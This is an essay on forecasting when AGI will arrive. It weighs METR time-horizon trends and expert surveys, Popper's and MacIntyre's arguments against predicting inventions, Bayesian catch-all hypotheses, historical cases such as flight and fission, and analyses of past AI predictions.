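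The model relates METR's time horizon to effective computation, and treats better methods as a steady product of research effort, with each further gain harder to find. It does not treat a new paradigm separately. The trend already accounts for one that resembles past improvements, but the forecasters have to adjust the result by judgment if a new paradigm would be a much larger improvement, or if progress will stop without it. In their update for early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague used a doubling time of about four to four and a half months for the time horizon, which reflects the recent pace of invention as well as the recent growth in computation.

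The Forecasting Research Institute collects judgments instead. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from a panel of experts and from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. To count as AGI in the report, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

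The condition matters when comparing these dates with others. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would reach an overall chance of 50% some years later.

Forecasters making a judgment of this kind can account for a new paradigm however they like. One panel member may expect current methods to be enough but regulation to delay them, while another expects a long wait for an invention, and both can answer 2050. The remaining 20% also combines different futures, including those in which nobody finds a necessary method, governments halt the work, or the panel can't agree that a machine qualifies. To separate these cases, a survey would have to ask each forecaster how likely current methods are to be sufficient, and then for one date assuming they are and another assuming they aren't.

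## Whether an invention can be predicted before it is made

A forecaster who thinks today's methods are insufficient has to predict when new ones will be invented. The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had proved that nobody can do this rationally. He was arguing against historicism, the view that scholars can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course.

### Popper's argument

Popper had criticised historicism since the 1930s as a method that produces nothing useful. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, where he claims to have gone further and refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The argument has five steps:

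1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can't be a theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism has an impossible aim.

Few people would deny the first step, and Popper points out that even someone who thinks ideas are by-products of material conditions has to accept it. The second step is the key one, as Mises Wire observes. Popper's short defence is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone could work out now what scientists will discover in 2040, they would be making the discovery now.

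In his longer defence, he imagines a predictor, a person or a machine, that tries to calculate its own future results. It has to carry out the reasoning that leads to those results, so it gets them no sooner than it would have anyway.

Popper ruled out only predictions of developments that depend on new knowledge. He allowed predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions, such as an economist's prediction about the effects of a tariff. His argument applies to a forecast of AGI if AGI requires a new idea, but not if larger versions of current systems would be enough.

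The argument also allows someone with an unpublished idea to predict that the rest of the world will learn of it. If Ilya Sutskever's undisclosed ideas about what today's models lack turn out to be right, he can make forecasts that outsiders can't make or check.

### MacIntyre's wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre develops an example he credits to Popper. Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and by doing so invents the wheel. MacIntyre concludes that predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, because the prediction would have to contain the concept.

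MacIntyre says "radically new" because people have predicted some inventions. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines, for example, but MacIntyre argues that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas. He also distinguishes foretelling something from predicting it on good grounds, and credits Verne only with foretelling.

By that standard, a machine that does most human jobs isn't a radically new concept either, because it combines the familiar concepts of a machine and a human job. People have described such machines for centuries without inventing them. Only the method of building one might be radically new.

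The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists the wheel example among the four sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre finds in human affairs. Two of the others are that people can't predict decisions they haven't made yet, and that rivals try to make themselves hard to predict. Both apply to AI, since progress depends partly on what competing companies decide to build.

MacIntyre also argues that no program could predict which unproved statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. He infers this from a 1936 result by the logician Alonzo Church, who showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether that statement has a proof.

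MacIntyre's conclusion doesn't follow from Church's theorem. The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every statement, but he asks the program to identify only some of the statements that mathematicians will prove. A program can find some provable statements by searching for proofs. He could answer that, as in the example of the wheel, the program would have proved those statements instead of predicting that others would. But a program could also estimate a conjecture's chances of being proved from how much progress mathematicians have made on it, and Church's theorem doesn't rule out such estimates, since they can sometimes be wrong.

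### Larson's case against dates for AGI

Erik Larson, in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the wheel passage and turns it against forecasts of human-level AI. His argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can predict a radical conceptual innovation.
2. General intelligence requires one, a "commonsense, generalizing component" that nobody can yet describe.
3. So nobody can predict when general intelligence will arrive.

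Anyone who gives a date therefore has to assume that no such innovation is needed. Larson thinks forecasters usually don't defend this assumption and simply suppose that success at narrow tasks such as games will scale up to general intelligence. *The End of Science?*, a later chapter of the book, repeats that current AI can't develop general intelligence without a fundamental discovery. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, notes that he calls human-level AI a "scientific unknown" rather than impossible.

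Larson is right that a date for AGI depends on some view about missing ideas. His claim that AGI requires a radically new concept is harder to defend, because it also concerns a method that nobody has. To know this, he would need either the solution or a proof that existing concepts can't provide one, and he has neither.

Larson expected that a machine able to understand ordinary language would need an invention no one had yet made. Less than two years after his book came out, ChatGPT was holding open-ended conversations, using a network design from 2017. Judged by what machines can do, much of what he thought required a new concept needed only further development of existing ones, though he can reply that ChatGPT doesn't really understand what it reads.

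The argument also counts against confident predictions that an invention won't happen. Larson approves when Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, refuses to guess a date for human-level AI. But in the same remark Bengio says it won't happen "in the next few years", which is also a prediction about the growth of knowledge.

The Technium, Kevin Kelly's technology blog, quotes Arthur C. Clarke on Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who decided that astronomers could never learn much about the stars beyond their positions. Soon after Comte's death in 1857, chemists and physicists showed that the spectroscope, which splits light into its colours, could reveal what stars are made of. Comte had reasoned sensibly from the instruments he knew, but he couldn't have imagined the spectroscope.

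Bengio's claim is safer than Comte's because it covers only a few years, and most years pass without a fundamental discovery on any given problem. But that defence relies on knowing how often discoveries happen, which would make them partly predictable.

### Predicting that a problem will be solved

Ballor, in *Tempering predictions of progress*, accepts MacIntyre's point that the content of a radical innovation can't be predicted, but says that people can still predict statistically that such innovations are likely. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have said that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. Listeners would have understood this prediction and known how to check it, even though it doesn't mention a wheel. Forecasts that define AGI by the work it can do similarly predict what an invention will do without saying how it will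 work.

Scientists sometimes specify quite precisely what an invention needs before anyone finds it. In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that hits an atom releases further neutrons. He didn't know which element would behave this way, and some of his guesses were wrong. Four years later, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could be split, and physicists soon confirmed that this released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

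The rate of discovery also shows some regularity. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. This suggests that once the groundwork exists, a discovery often doesn't depend on one person's luck. MacIntyre himself accepts that researchers can explain why some periods produce more discoveries than others. Larson quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's view that new ideas are most likely where there are many well-trained minds and where people value intellect. A forecaster could use Wiener's claim about rates of discovery.

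The best objection to forecasting from the rate of past discoveries is that a rate for discoveries in general doesn't apply to the particular discovery that AGI needs. Larson mentions that perpetual motion attracted many of the best minds of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A forecaster in 1750 impressed by progress in engineering might have given it a good chance, but the laws of thermodynamics rule it out. Brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, but that doesn't guarantee that people will soon find another way to produce it. Lists of past discoveries are also biased, because they leave out problems that people worked on but never solved.

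Even when a problem does have a solution, experts can badly misjudge how far away it is. According to the mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel, David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his time, made predictions about three unsolved problems in a lecture in about 1920. Hilbert hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He thought the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody there would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it isn't a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. He had the order backwards. The proof that 2^√2 is transcendental came first, in 1930, and Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, when the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved.

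A solution can also matter for more than the question it answers. Turing's theorem of 1936 settled a question that Hilbert had posed in 1928, so a mathematician could reasonably have expected somebody to answer it, although MacIntyre uses the theorem as his example of something nobody could have rationally predicted. In proving the theorem, Turing also described a universal machine, which nobody had asked for and which became the theoretical model for the modern computer.

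A forecaster can reasonably give a probability that somebody will solve a clearly stated problem. But Popper and MacIntyre's argument does remove one important kind of evidence. A forecaster has no design for an unknown method, so they can't count the remaining steps as an engineer can to estimate a bridge's opening date. The range of plausible dates therefore has to be much wider.

### The charge of faith

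In 2012 Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that people who believe in the Singularity are fideists, meaning that their belief rests on faith instead of reasons. They took the Singularity to mean the arrival of machines more intelligent than people.

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" compares the Singularity with the miracles of Christian creeds, since both are weighty, unobservable now and far away in time. It argues that belief in the Singularity meets neither the standard of a rationalist, who wants a sound deduction from secure premises, nor that of an empiricist, who wants evidence. It concludes that believers aren't entitled to their belief, but doesn't predict that the Singularity won't happen.

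Bringsjord and his colleagues also criticized an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, which starts from the premise that human-level AI will eventually exist unless something prevents it. They replied that human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer. Mathematicians have defined machines with that kind of power, including ones that complete infinitely many steps. If minds worked like those machines and AI didn't, AI could never match them, so the premise isn't certain.

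In one of two replies printed with the chapter, Michael Anissimov, a writer on future technology, objected that the chapter gave no reason to think that minds exceed ordinary computers. He argued that decades of cognitive science point the other way, and that people have often been wrong to think that humans are special. This is a good answer to the speculation about minds, but it supports only the possibility of human-level AI, not any particular date.

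Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity, conceded that the combination of reasoning and experiment that scientists aim for is rarely available for future technology. He recommended instead describing several scenarios and then watching for the signs and benchmarks that would distinguish them. He also tolerated some faith, because entrepreneurs without it would fail less often but would also delay or lose many innovations.

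Vinge added that the chapter itself proposed an interesting milestone, a machine that writes a program from a mathematical description of a simple function. He thought the computers of 2012 might already be able to do this. Language models now do it routinely. Believers in the Singularity can cite this as evidence of progress, though it doesn't prove that the Singularity is coming.

Whether the charge of faith is fair depends on how confident the believer is. Showing that a premise is uncertain refutes somebody who claims to be certain, but not somebody who claims a 30% chance. Bringsjord and his colleagues made a stronger point when they said that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. An argument with several uncertain steps is usually even weaker than its weakest step. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all three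 are right is about 51%.

### The catch-all hypothesis

A forecaster needs some way to assign a probability to a method nobody has thought of yet. Philosophers of science have a similar problem with theories. A scientist's probabilities for all possible explanations must add up to 1, but the scientist can list only the explanations somebody has thought of. In 1970 the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony discussed a "catch-all hypothesis" that covers all the others.

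Suppose a forecaster assumes that some method will eventually produce machines that surpass people, and estimates which will do it first. The forecaster gives the known forms of learning a probability of 0.5, the other known routes 0.3, and a catch-all for everything else 0.2. The catch-all includes any new kind of learning that nobody can yet describe. If the other known routes turn out to be hopeless, the forecaster divides the remaining probabilities by 0.7 so that they add up to 1. The known forms of learning rise to 0.71 and the catch-all to 0.29.

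Eliminating the known rivals has raised the probabilities of learning and of the catch-all for unknown methods in the same proportion, so learning is still two and a half times as likely as the catch-all. A forecaster who left out the catch-all would have started with 0.625 for learning and 0.375 for the other routes, and would end up giving learning a probability of 1. Much of the apparent strength of the elimination argument for learning comes from this omission.

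The example also assumes that some method will succeed. If the forecaster gives a 50% chance that none will this century, the same elimination produces different numbers:

| Outcome | Success assumed: before | Success assumed: after | Failure possible: before | Failure possible: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known forms of learning | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Other known routes | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
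| Catch-all | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| No method succeeds | n/a | n/a | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Learning now rises by only four percentage points, and "no method succeeds" gains more than learning and the catch-all combined.

These calculations use only the fact that the other routes have been ruled out, but the reasons for ruling them out may also bear on the remaining options. If the way those routes failed is twice as likely under an unknown method as under learning, the forecaster should double the weight of the catch-all relative to learning. That gives 0.56 for learning and 0.44 for the catch-all, instead of 0.71 and 0.29.

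Nobody can say what evidence to expect from a method without knowing what the method is. The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised this objection in 1990, arguing that scientists would have to predict the future course of science, which Popper had said they couldn't do. Salmon suggested comparing only the listed theories with one another, which removes the need for a catch-all covering the theories nobody has thought of yet. A forecaster who does this can say that machine learning is more promising than brain emulation, but not that machine learning will probably succeed.

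Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate the probability of "something else" when its possibilities aren't listed. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people why a car might fail to start. On average, people put the probability that the cause was something other than the battery, fuel system or engine at 0.22. When the researchers divided this category into specific causes, the total rose to 0.44. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. Listing the specific causes corrects the mistake for cars, but forecasters can't list methods that haven't been invented.

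### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that the history of science gives good reason to take the catch-all seriously. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they consider. Stanford found that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence available at the time and that later scientists accepted. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

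One of Stanford's main cases is heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's features to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, so rejecting the rival theories he knew about wouldn't have led him to the right one.

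Critics reply that science has changed since Darwin's time. Many more people now search for alternatives, with better methods, so their lists may be more complete. This is plausible for AI, where thousands of researchers try new ideas every year, though most work on variations of one approach.

Inventions also differ from theories in that several methods may solve the same practical problem, while at most one of several conflicting theories can be true. An inventor can therefore succeed without having thought of the best method. In 1714, for example, Isaac Newton told a committee of Parliament about several ways to find a ship's longitude, including a very accurate watch and careful observation of the Moon. He said that nobody had yet made a watch that could cope with a ship's motion and changes in temperature. The watch and the Moon method both worked about half a century later.

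Anyone who predicted in 1714 that a completely unknown method would succeed would have been wrong, whereas Comte was wrong because he ignored that possibility. Two examples can't establish how often the solution is missing from the list of candidate methods. Estimating this would require many lists that experts wrote down in advance, including lists for problems that nobody ever solved.

### When a new option appears

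When somebody describes a new method, it needs its own probability, and the simplest rule is to take that from the catch-all. In the original example, a forecaster might move 0.12 from the catch-all to the new method, leaving 0.08 there and keeping machine learning at 0.5. The philosopher John Earman pointed out that if forecasters do this repeatedly, each new idea gets a share of a smaller remainder, so later ideas start with almost no chance, however good they are.

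In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a more flexible rule called "reverse Bayesianism". When people become aware of a new possibility, they keep the ratios between the probabilities of those they already knew about. If a new method seems to deserve a probability of 0.2, but the forecaster still wants to allow for other surprises, every other probability can shrink by a fifth. Learning falls to 0.40, the other known routes to 0.24 and the catch-all to 0.16. Learning is still five-thirds as likely as the other known routes.

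Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities shouldn't always stay the same when a new one is added. For example, if the new method succeeded by combining a small network with a large body of hand-written rules, that would be a reason to consider hand-written knowledge more promising than before. The probability of learning relative to the other routes should then change.

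In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn suggested leaving the probability of the catch-all, which covers methods not on the list, unspecified. The forecaster then says that learning has a 62.5% chance if the answer is already on the list, and gives no probability that it is. This avoids inventing a number, but it can't produce an overall date, because that depends on how likely the unlisted methods are and how soon somebody might find them.

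The probability assigned to the catch-all also depends on how surprising the new method was. A forecaster who had expected something like it can lower the probability of the remaining unknown methods, but one who had thought the list was nearly complete may have good reason to raise it, because the list turned out to be less complete than they thought.

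## How to judge an argument that rests on an unknown method

Even after we give unlisted methods a probability, we still have to estimate when one of them will be found. People usually do this with one of two short arguments. Optimists say somebody may find the missing method soon, so machines that surpass people could arrive early. Pessimists say nobody knows how to build such machines, so they must be a long way off. Both start from the fact that nobody can yet describe the method, but they reach opposite conclusions about timing.

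### Two arguments from ignorance

The optimist's argument relies on the premise that somebody may find the method next year. That is true whether the chance of discovery is 10% a year or 0.1%, but reaching an even chance of discovery takes about seven years at the first rate and nearly 700 at the second. The premise therefore can't favour one date over the other.

The pessimist's argument is also limited, because the fact that nobody can describe the method yet may be only weak evidence that it is far away. Suppose a forecaster thinks the method is equally likely to be three years away or fifty. Nobody could describe it now if it were fifty years away, but there might still be an 80% chance that nobody could if it were three. Learning that nobody can describe it would then lower the chance of the early date only from 50% to 44%.

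A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) compares the wait for such a machine to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the roll that succeeds, so the estimate is correct every time but gives no warning that success is near.

An idea takes time to become a working machine, which supports the pessimist's case. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), says new research ideas need ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. By his count, neural networks took about sixty. If the missing method is also a new idea, machines that surpass humans look unlikely before the late 2030s.

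But Brooks also describes a "gold rush" after an idea is established, when major refinements arrive about every six months. The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. So the delay depends on whether the missing method is a new foundation or a refinement of an old one, and nobody can tell which until someone describes the method.

### What has to be added

Six kinds of evidence can improve on "nobody knows how":

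- A proof that the goal is physically possible, as birds provided for flight. This removes the worry that nobody can ever succeed, but people watched birds for thousands of years before they flew, so it doesn't help with the date.
- A measured rate of past discoveries on the same problem. This bears on timing, as long as the count leaves out discoveries that merely happened in the same field.
- Partial successes that shrink the gap. These bear on timing only if somebody can measure the remaining distance in the same units as the progress.
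- Growing effort and resources. More people and money mean more attempts each year, which brings the date forward if the goal is reachable. If it isn't, they make no difference, and centuries of alchemy never turned lead into gold.
- A list of what is missing. This bears on timing if each item has its own estimate and the list is nearly complete.
- An observation that would count against the claim. This supplies no date, but it shows whether the claim is about timing at all. If nothing that happens in the next ten years could embarrass a forecaster, the forecast tells people nothing about those ten years.

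### Powered flight

In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested that flight might belong to a class of problems people can never solve. Two years earlier he had argued that a flying machine would need a new metal or a new force to carry even one person. He thought birds proved little about heavier machines, because weight grows with the cube of a machine's size, and wing area only with the square.

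His geometry was right, but lift also grows with the square of speed. If every dimension doubles, the machine weighs eight times as much and has four times the wing area, so it must fly 1.41 times as fast to stay up. That takes roughly 1.41 times as much power per kilogram, and petrol engines were rapidly becoming lighter for their power.

Anyone who looked in 1903 could have found partial successes in flight. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before his death in 1896. That year Samuel Langley flew an unmanned steam-powered model for about a kilometre. In September 1901 Wilbur Wright told a meeting of engineers in Chicago that a flying machine needed wings that could lift it, an engine, and a way to balance and steer. He thought others had largely solved the first two problems, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved the third.

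Yet Yudkowsky recounts that only weeks before that speech, Wilbur had told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. Their latest glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, found that the standard figures were misleading them, and had a controllable glider by the autumn of 1902. They flew under power on 17 December 1903. Wilbur's list was a much better guide to the date than the estimate he made when he was discouraged after a bad season.

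### Rutherford, Szilard and atomic energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. He was right about the method he knew, which was to split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, and a proton carried only about half a million, but almost every proton missed. Even at a generous estimate of one hit per million protons, the experimenters would have put in about 30,000 times as much energy as they got out.

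Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of the chain reaction within weeks. Whether a chain reaction works depends on k, the average number of further splits that each split causes. A single split leads to an average of kⁿ splits in the nth round. The reaction dies out if k is 0.9, but if k is 2, the eightieth round alone has about 10²⁴ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

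Szilard was missing only a suitable element, and there were about ninety to try. But he had no partial successes. In December 1938, after years of searching, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent, to say that the patent no longer seemed worth keeping. The chemists in Berlin split uranium that same month.

Yudkowsky reports that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, since things with a 10% chance do happen, and Fermi revised his view as measurements came in. His test piles of uranium and graphite implied a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 0.87 in 1941 and slightly over 1, the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction, by the summer of 1942. The reactor ran that December. Because the work was secret, only people inside the project could see the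 goal getting closer.

### Fusion and gravitational waves

In a 2018 essay that AI Impacts quotes, Rodney Brooks gave examples of slower progress. He observed that controlled fusion had been forty years away for well over sixty years. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and in 1967 Rainer Weiss sketched the detection method that eventually worked, but nobody detected one until 2015. Brooks suspected that human-level AI was a harder problem of the same kind and would take hundreds of years.

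Fusion meets more of the tests than its reputation suggests. We know it's possible because the Sun runs on it, and physicists have known since the 1950s that in a reactor, the product of the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it stays hot must exceed a certain value. Between about 1970 and the late 1990s, experiments raised this product about 10,000-fold, to within a factor of ten of that value. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha wrongly predicted controlled fusion within twenty years, but that was before most of this progress, when the worst problems with keeping the fuel in place were still unknown.

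Then progress slowed, largely because the next step required a far larger machine. A 1976 US government plan had given dates that depended on the budget, from about 1990 with maximum effort to possibly never if spending stayed low. Actual spending fell short of most of those budgets, which partly explains the delay.

Choosing the wrong gap can also make success look closer than it is. In December 2022 a laser experiment in California released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and a power station would have to generate enough electricity to run its lasers too.

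The history of gravitational waves supports Brooks less than it appears to. He describes 99 years of people looking, but nobody built a detector for more than forty of those years, until Joseph Weber began the first serious search around 1960. Years in which nobody tried are poor evidence that a problem is hard, and people have put a great deal of effort into AI.

Forecasts also became much better once the method was known. In 2010 the gravitational-wave detector teams estimated that their existing instruments would detect a merger of two neutron stars about once in fifty years, and that upgraded instruments at full sensitivity would detect about forty a year. The upgraded instruments caught their first signal within days of starting up in 2015, though it came from black holes.

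### Why remembered cases mislead

People tell the stories of Newcomb and Rutherford because both men were proved wrong so soon afterwards. Hardly anyone remembers the experts who correctly doubted the nuclear-powered aeroplane. If experts dismiss 1,000 proposed inventions and are right about 950 of them, historians will repeat a handful of the 50 mistakes, and a reader who knows only those will wrongly conclude that expert doubt means an invention is close.

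Brooks's examples have the opposite bias because he chose problems that took a long time to solve. We can't tell from either collection how often a dismissed invention arrives within ten years. To estimate that, somebody would have to gather and score all the predictions people made about a technology, not just the famous ones.

### Dreyfus and the first step

In his 1965 paper *Alchemy and AI*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers kept having an early success, making grand claims, meeting unexpected difficulties and then losing heart. He later adopted the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term for the underlying mistake, the "first-step fallacy", which is treating limited early success as a sign that a project will eventually reach its goal. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and assuming one will reach the sky.

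This is a good objection to some uses of partial success, because a first step is evidence about the last one only if the steps in between are of a similar kind. In the 1960s, programs that played passable chess were no help in judging how hard it would be to understand a sentence, because they worked by searching through moves. The objection is weaker when someone can measure the whole gap, as Fermi could.

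Yudkowsky gives another reason to expect early successes to mislead. People are unsure how hard each impressive task is, so machines tend to master first the tasks whose difficulty people had overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mostly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought, and only a little about progress in AI.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found Dreyfus's paper remarkably perceptive, especially about ambiguity in language and the importance of context, but thought he pushed his conclusions too far. He wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near and that no one could yet work directly towards intelligent machines. He didn't foresee that researchers would invent ways around the problems he had identified.

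Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people of varying skill.

Armstrong and colleagues compared Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers were leading experts who had built working systems. They broke the problem into parts and hoped that ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of them in two months. By any reasonable standard of 1965, their judgement deserved more trust than that of Dreyfus, an outsider with no experience in the field, but he turned out to be closer to the truth. The organisers had listed what was missing but did not know how long each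 item would take.

### The database of AI predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to score AI predictions systematically rather than rely on anecdotes. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for roughly human-level machines. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. If somebody gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.

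The predicted dates showed no sign of converging, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test it fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so there was little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. There was more support for another folk theory, that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. Of 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The fifteen predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

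That conclusion was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how people reached their predictions, where "expert authority" was one possible answer. Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. By then, Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the finding in their 2014 paper.

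Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's actual occupation, and Grace published his results. The table below shows them alongside the median dates that AI Impacts calculated for predictions since 2000.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI over 75 years ahead | Median date, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
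| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups clearly differ, but the table doesn't show which is right. People who work on AGI may know more, or they may have chosen that work because they already thought success was near. AI Impacts (2015) found another sign of selection. Surveys, which also reach people who wouldn't otherwise have spoken up, have a median predicted date about a decade later than voluntary public statements.

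The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed. By 2012, a 1980 prediction that AI was twenty years away could have failed, but a prediction of sixty years could not. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that failed predictions are therefore disproportionately short-range, so their resemblance to the whole set doesn't show that new predictions share the old errors.

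The results also depend on how dates are coded. When AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reinterpreted the same statements as the earliest year by which each person thought AI was more likely than not, the median moved from 2030 to 2037 and the mean from 2040 to 2067.

The forecasts are still widely scattered, with a cluster around twenty years. Anyone who thinks the chance of success is the same every year will always forecast the same wait, like the person rolling the die, so the cluster doesn't prove bad reasoning. But if the median wait is twenty years, the chance of sixty years without success is only one in eight. Forecasters who kept saying twenty years therefore needed new evidence of progress to offset the years without success.

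Armstrong and Sotala also explained why predictions were likely to vary so much. Experts judge best when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the date of AGI gets that kind of feedback. They also separated "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight". Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. Their example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone could predict when it would come. They thought the problem's age hinted that a proof wasn't imminent. The proof by Alpöge and Claude came 14 years later. Laplace's rule, applied in 2012 to 153 years without a proof, would have given about an 8% chance of one within 14 years.

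### Why nearness is hard to see

Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay explains why even the best-informed people may miss an invention that is close. It draws on experiments from 1968 in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave when it sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky argues that there will be no such alarm for AGI, and that people will be able to explain away any signs of it until the machine exists.

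Yudkowsky's main argument is that researchers who say AGI is fifty years away are often reporting that they can't see how to build it with their present tools. An inventor like Wilbur Wright could have said the same about flight whether it was fifty years away or two. Progress also depends on the people who know most, so someone with average knowledge of a field will be among the last to find out that an advance is close. And tools improve quickly enough that, when Yudkowsky asked around informally in 2017, the most common answer was that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years earlier.

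He once asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, the common-sense test about trophies and suitcases. The Winograd prediction seems to have held, but only narrowly, since a model reached 90% months after the two years ended.

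One reader in MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of the essay objected that AI has had the opposite problem, since people have been calling it ten years away for decades. This objection is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. If not knowing how to build AGI feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty, that feeling is not evidence that AGI is close either. His argument supports a wide range of dates and his practical conclusion that nobody should wait for a clear signal before preparing.

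If outsiders find no trace of an advanced system in published work, that is evidence, though weak, that none exists. The evidence is weaker when laboratories publish less. In October 2026, OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from a model it hadn't released.

### AI in 2012 and in late 2026

The year 2012 makes a useful comparison, because Armstrong and Sotala published their study then and deep learning had just won its image-recognition contest.

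| Evidence | 2012 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical possibility | Human brains | Human brains |
| Measured rate | Error rates on narrow tests | Length of software tasks, doubling every four to seven months |
| Partial successes | Separate systems for chess, quizzes and images | Single models that do mathematics, write code and learn small games |
| Effort | Winning image network trained on two gaming cards in about a week | Vast computing centres and far more researchers |
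| List of what is missing | No agreed list | Learning on the job, physical skill, reliability over long tasks |
| What would count against the claim | Rarely stated | Sometimes stated, with dates |

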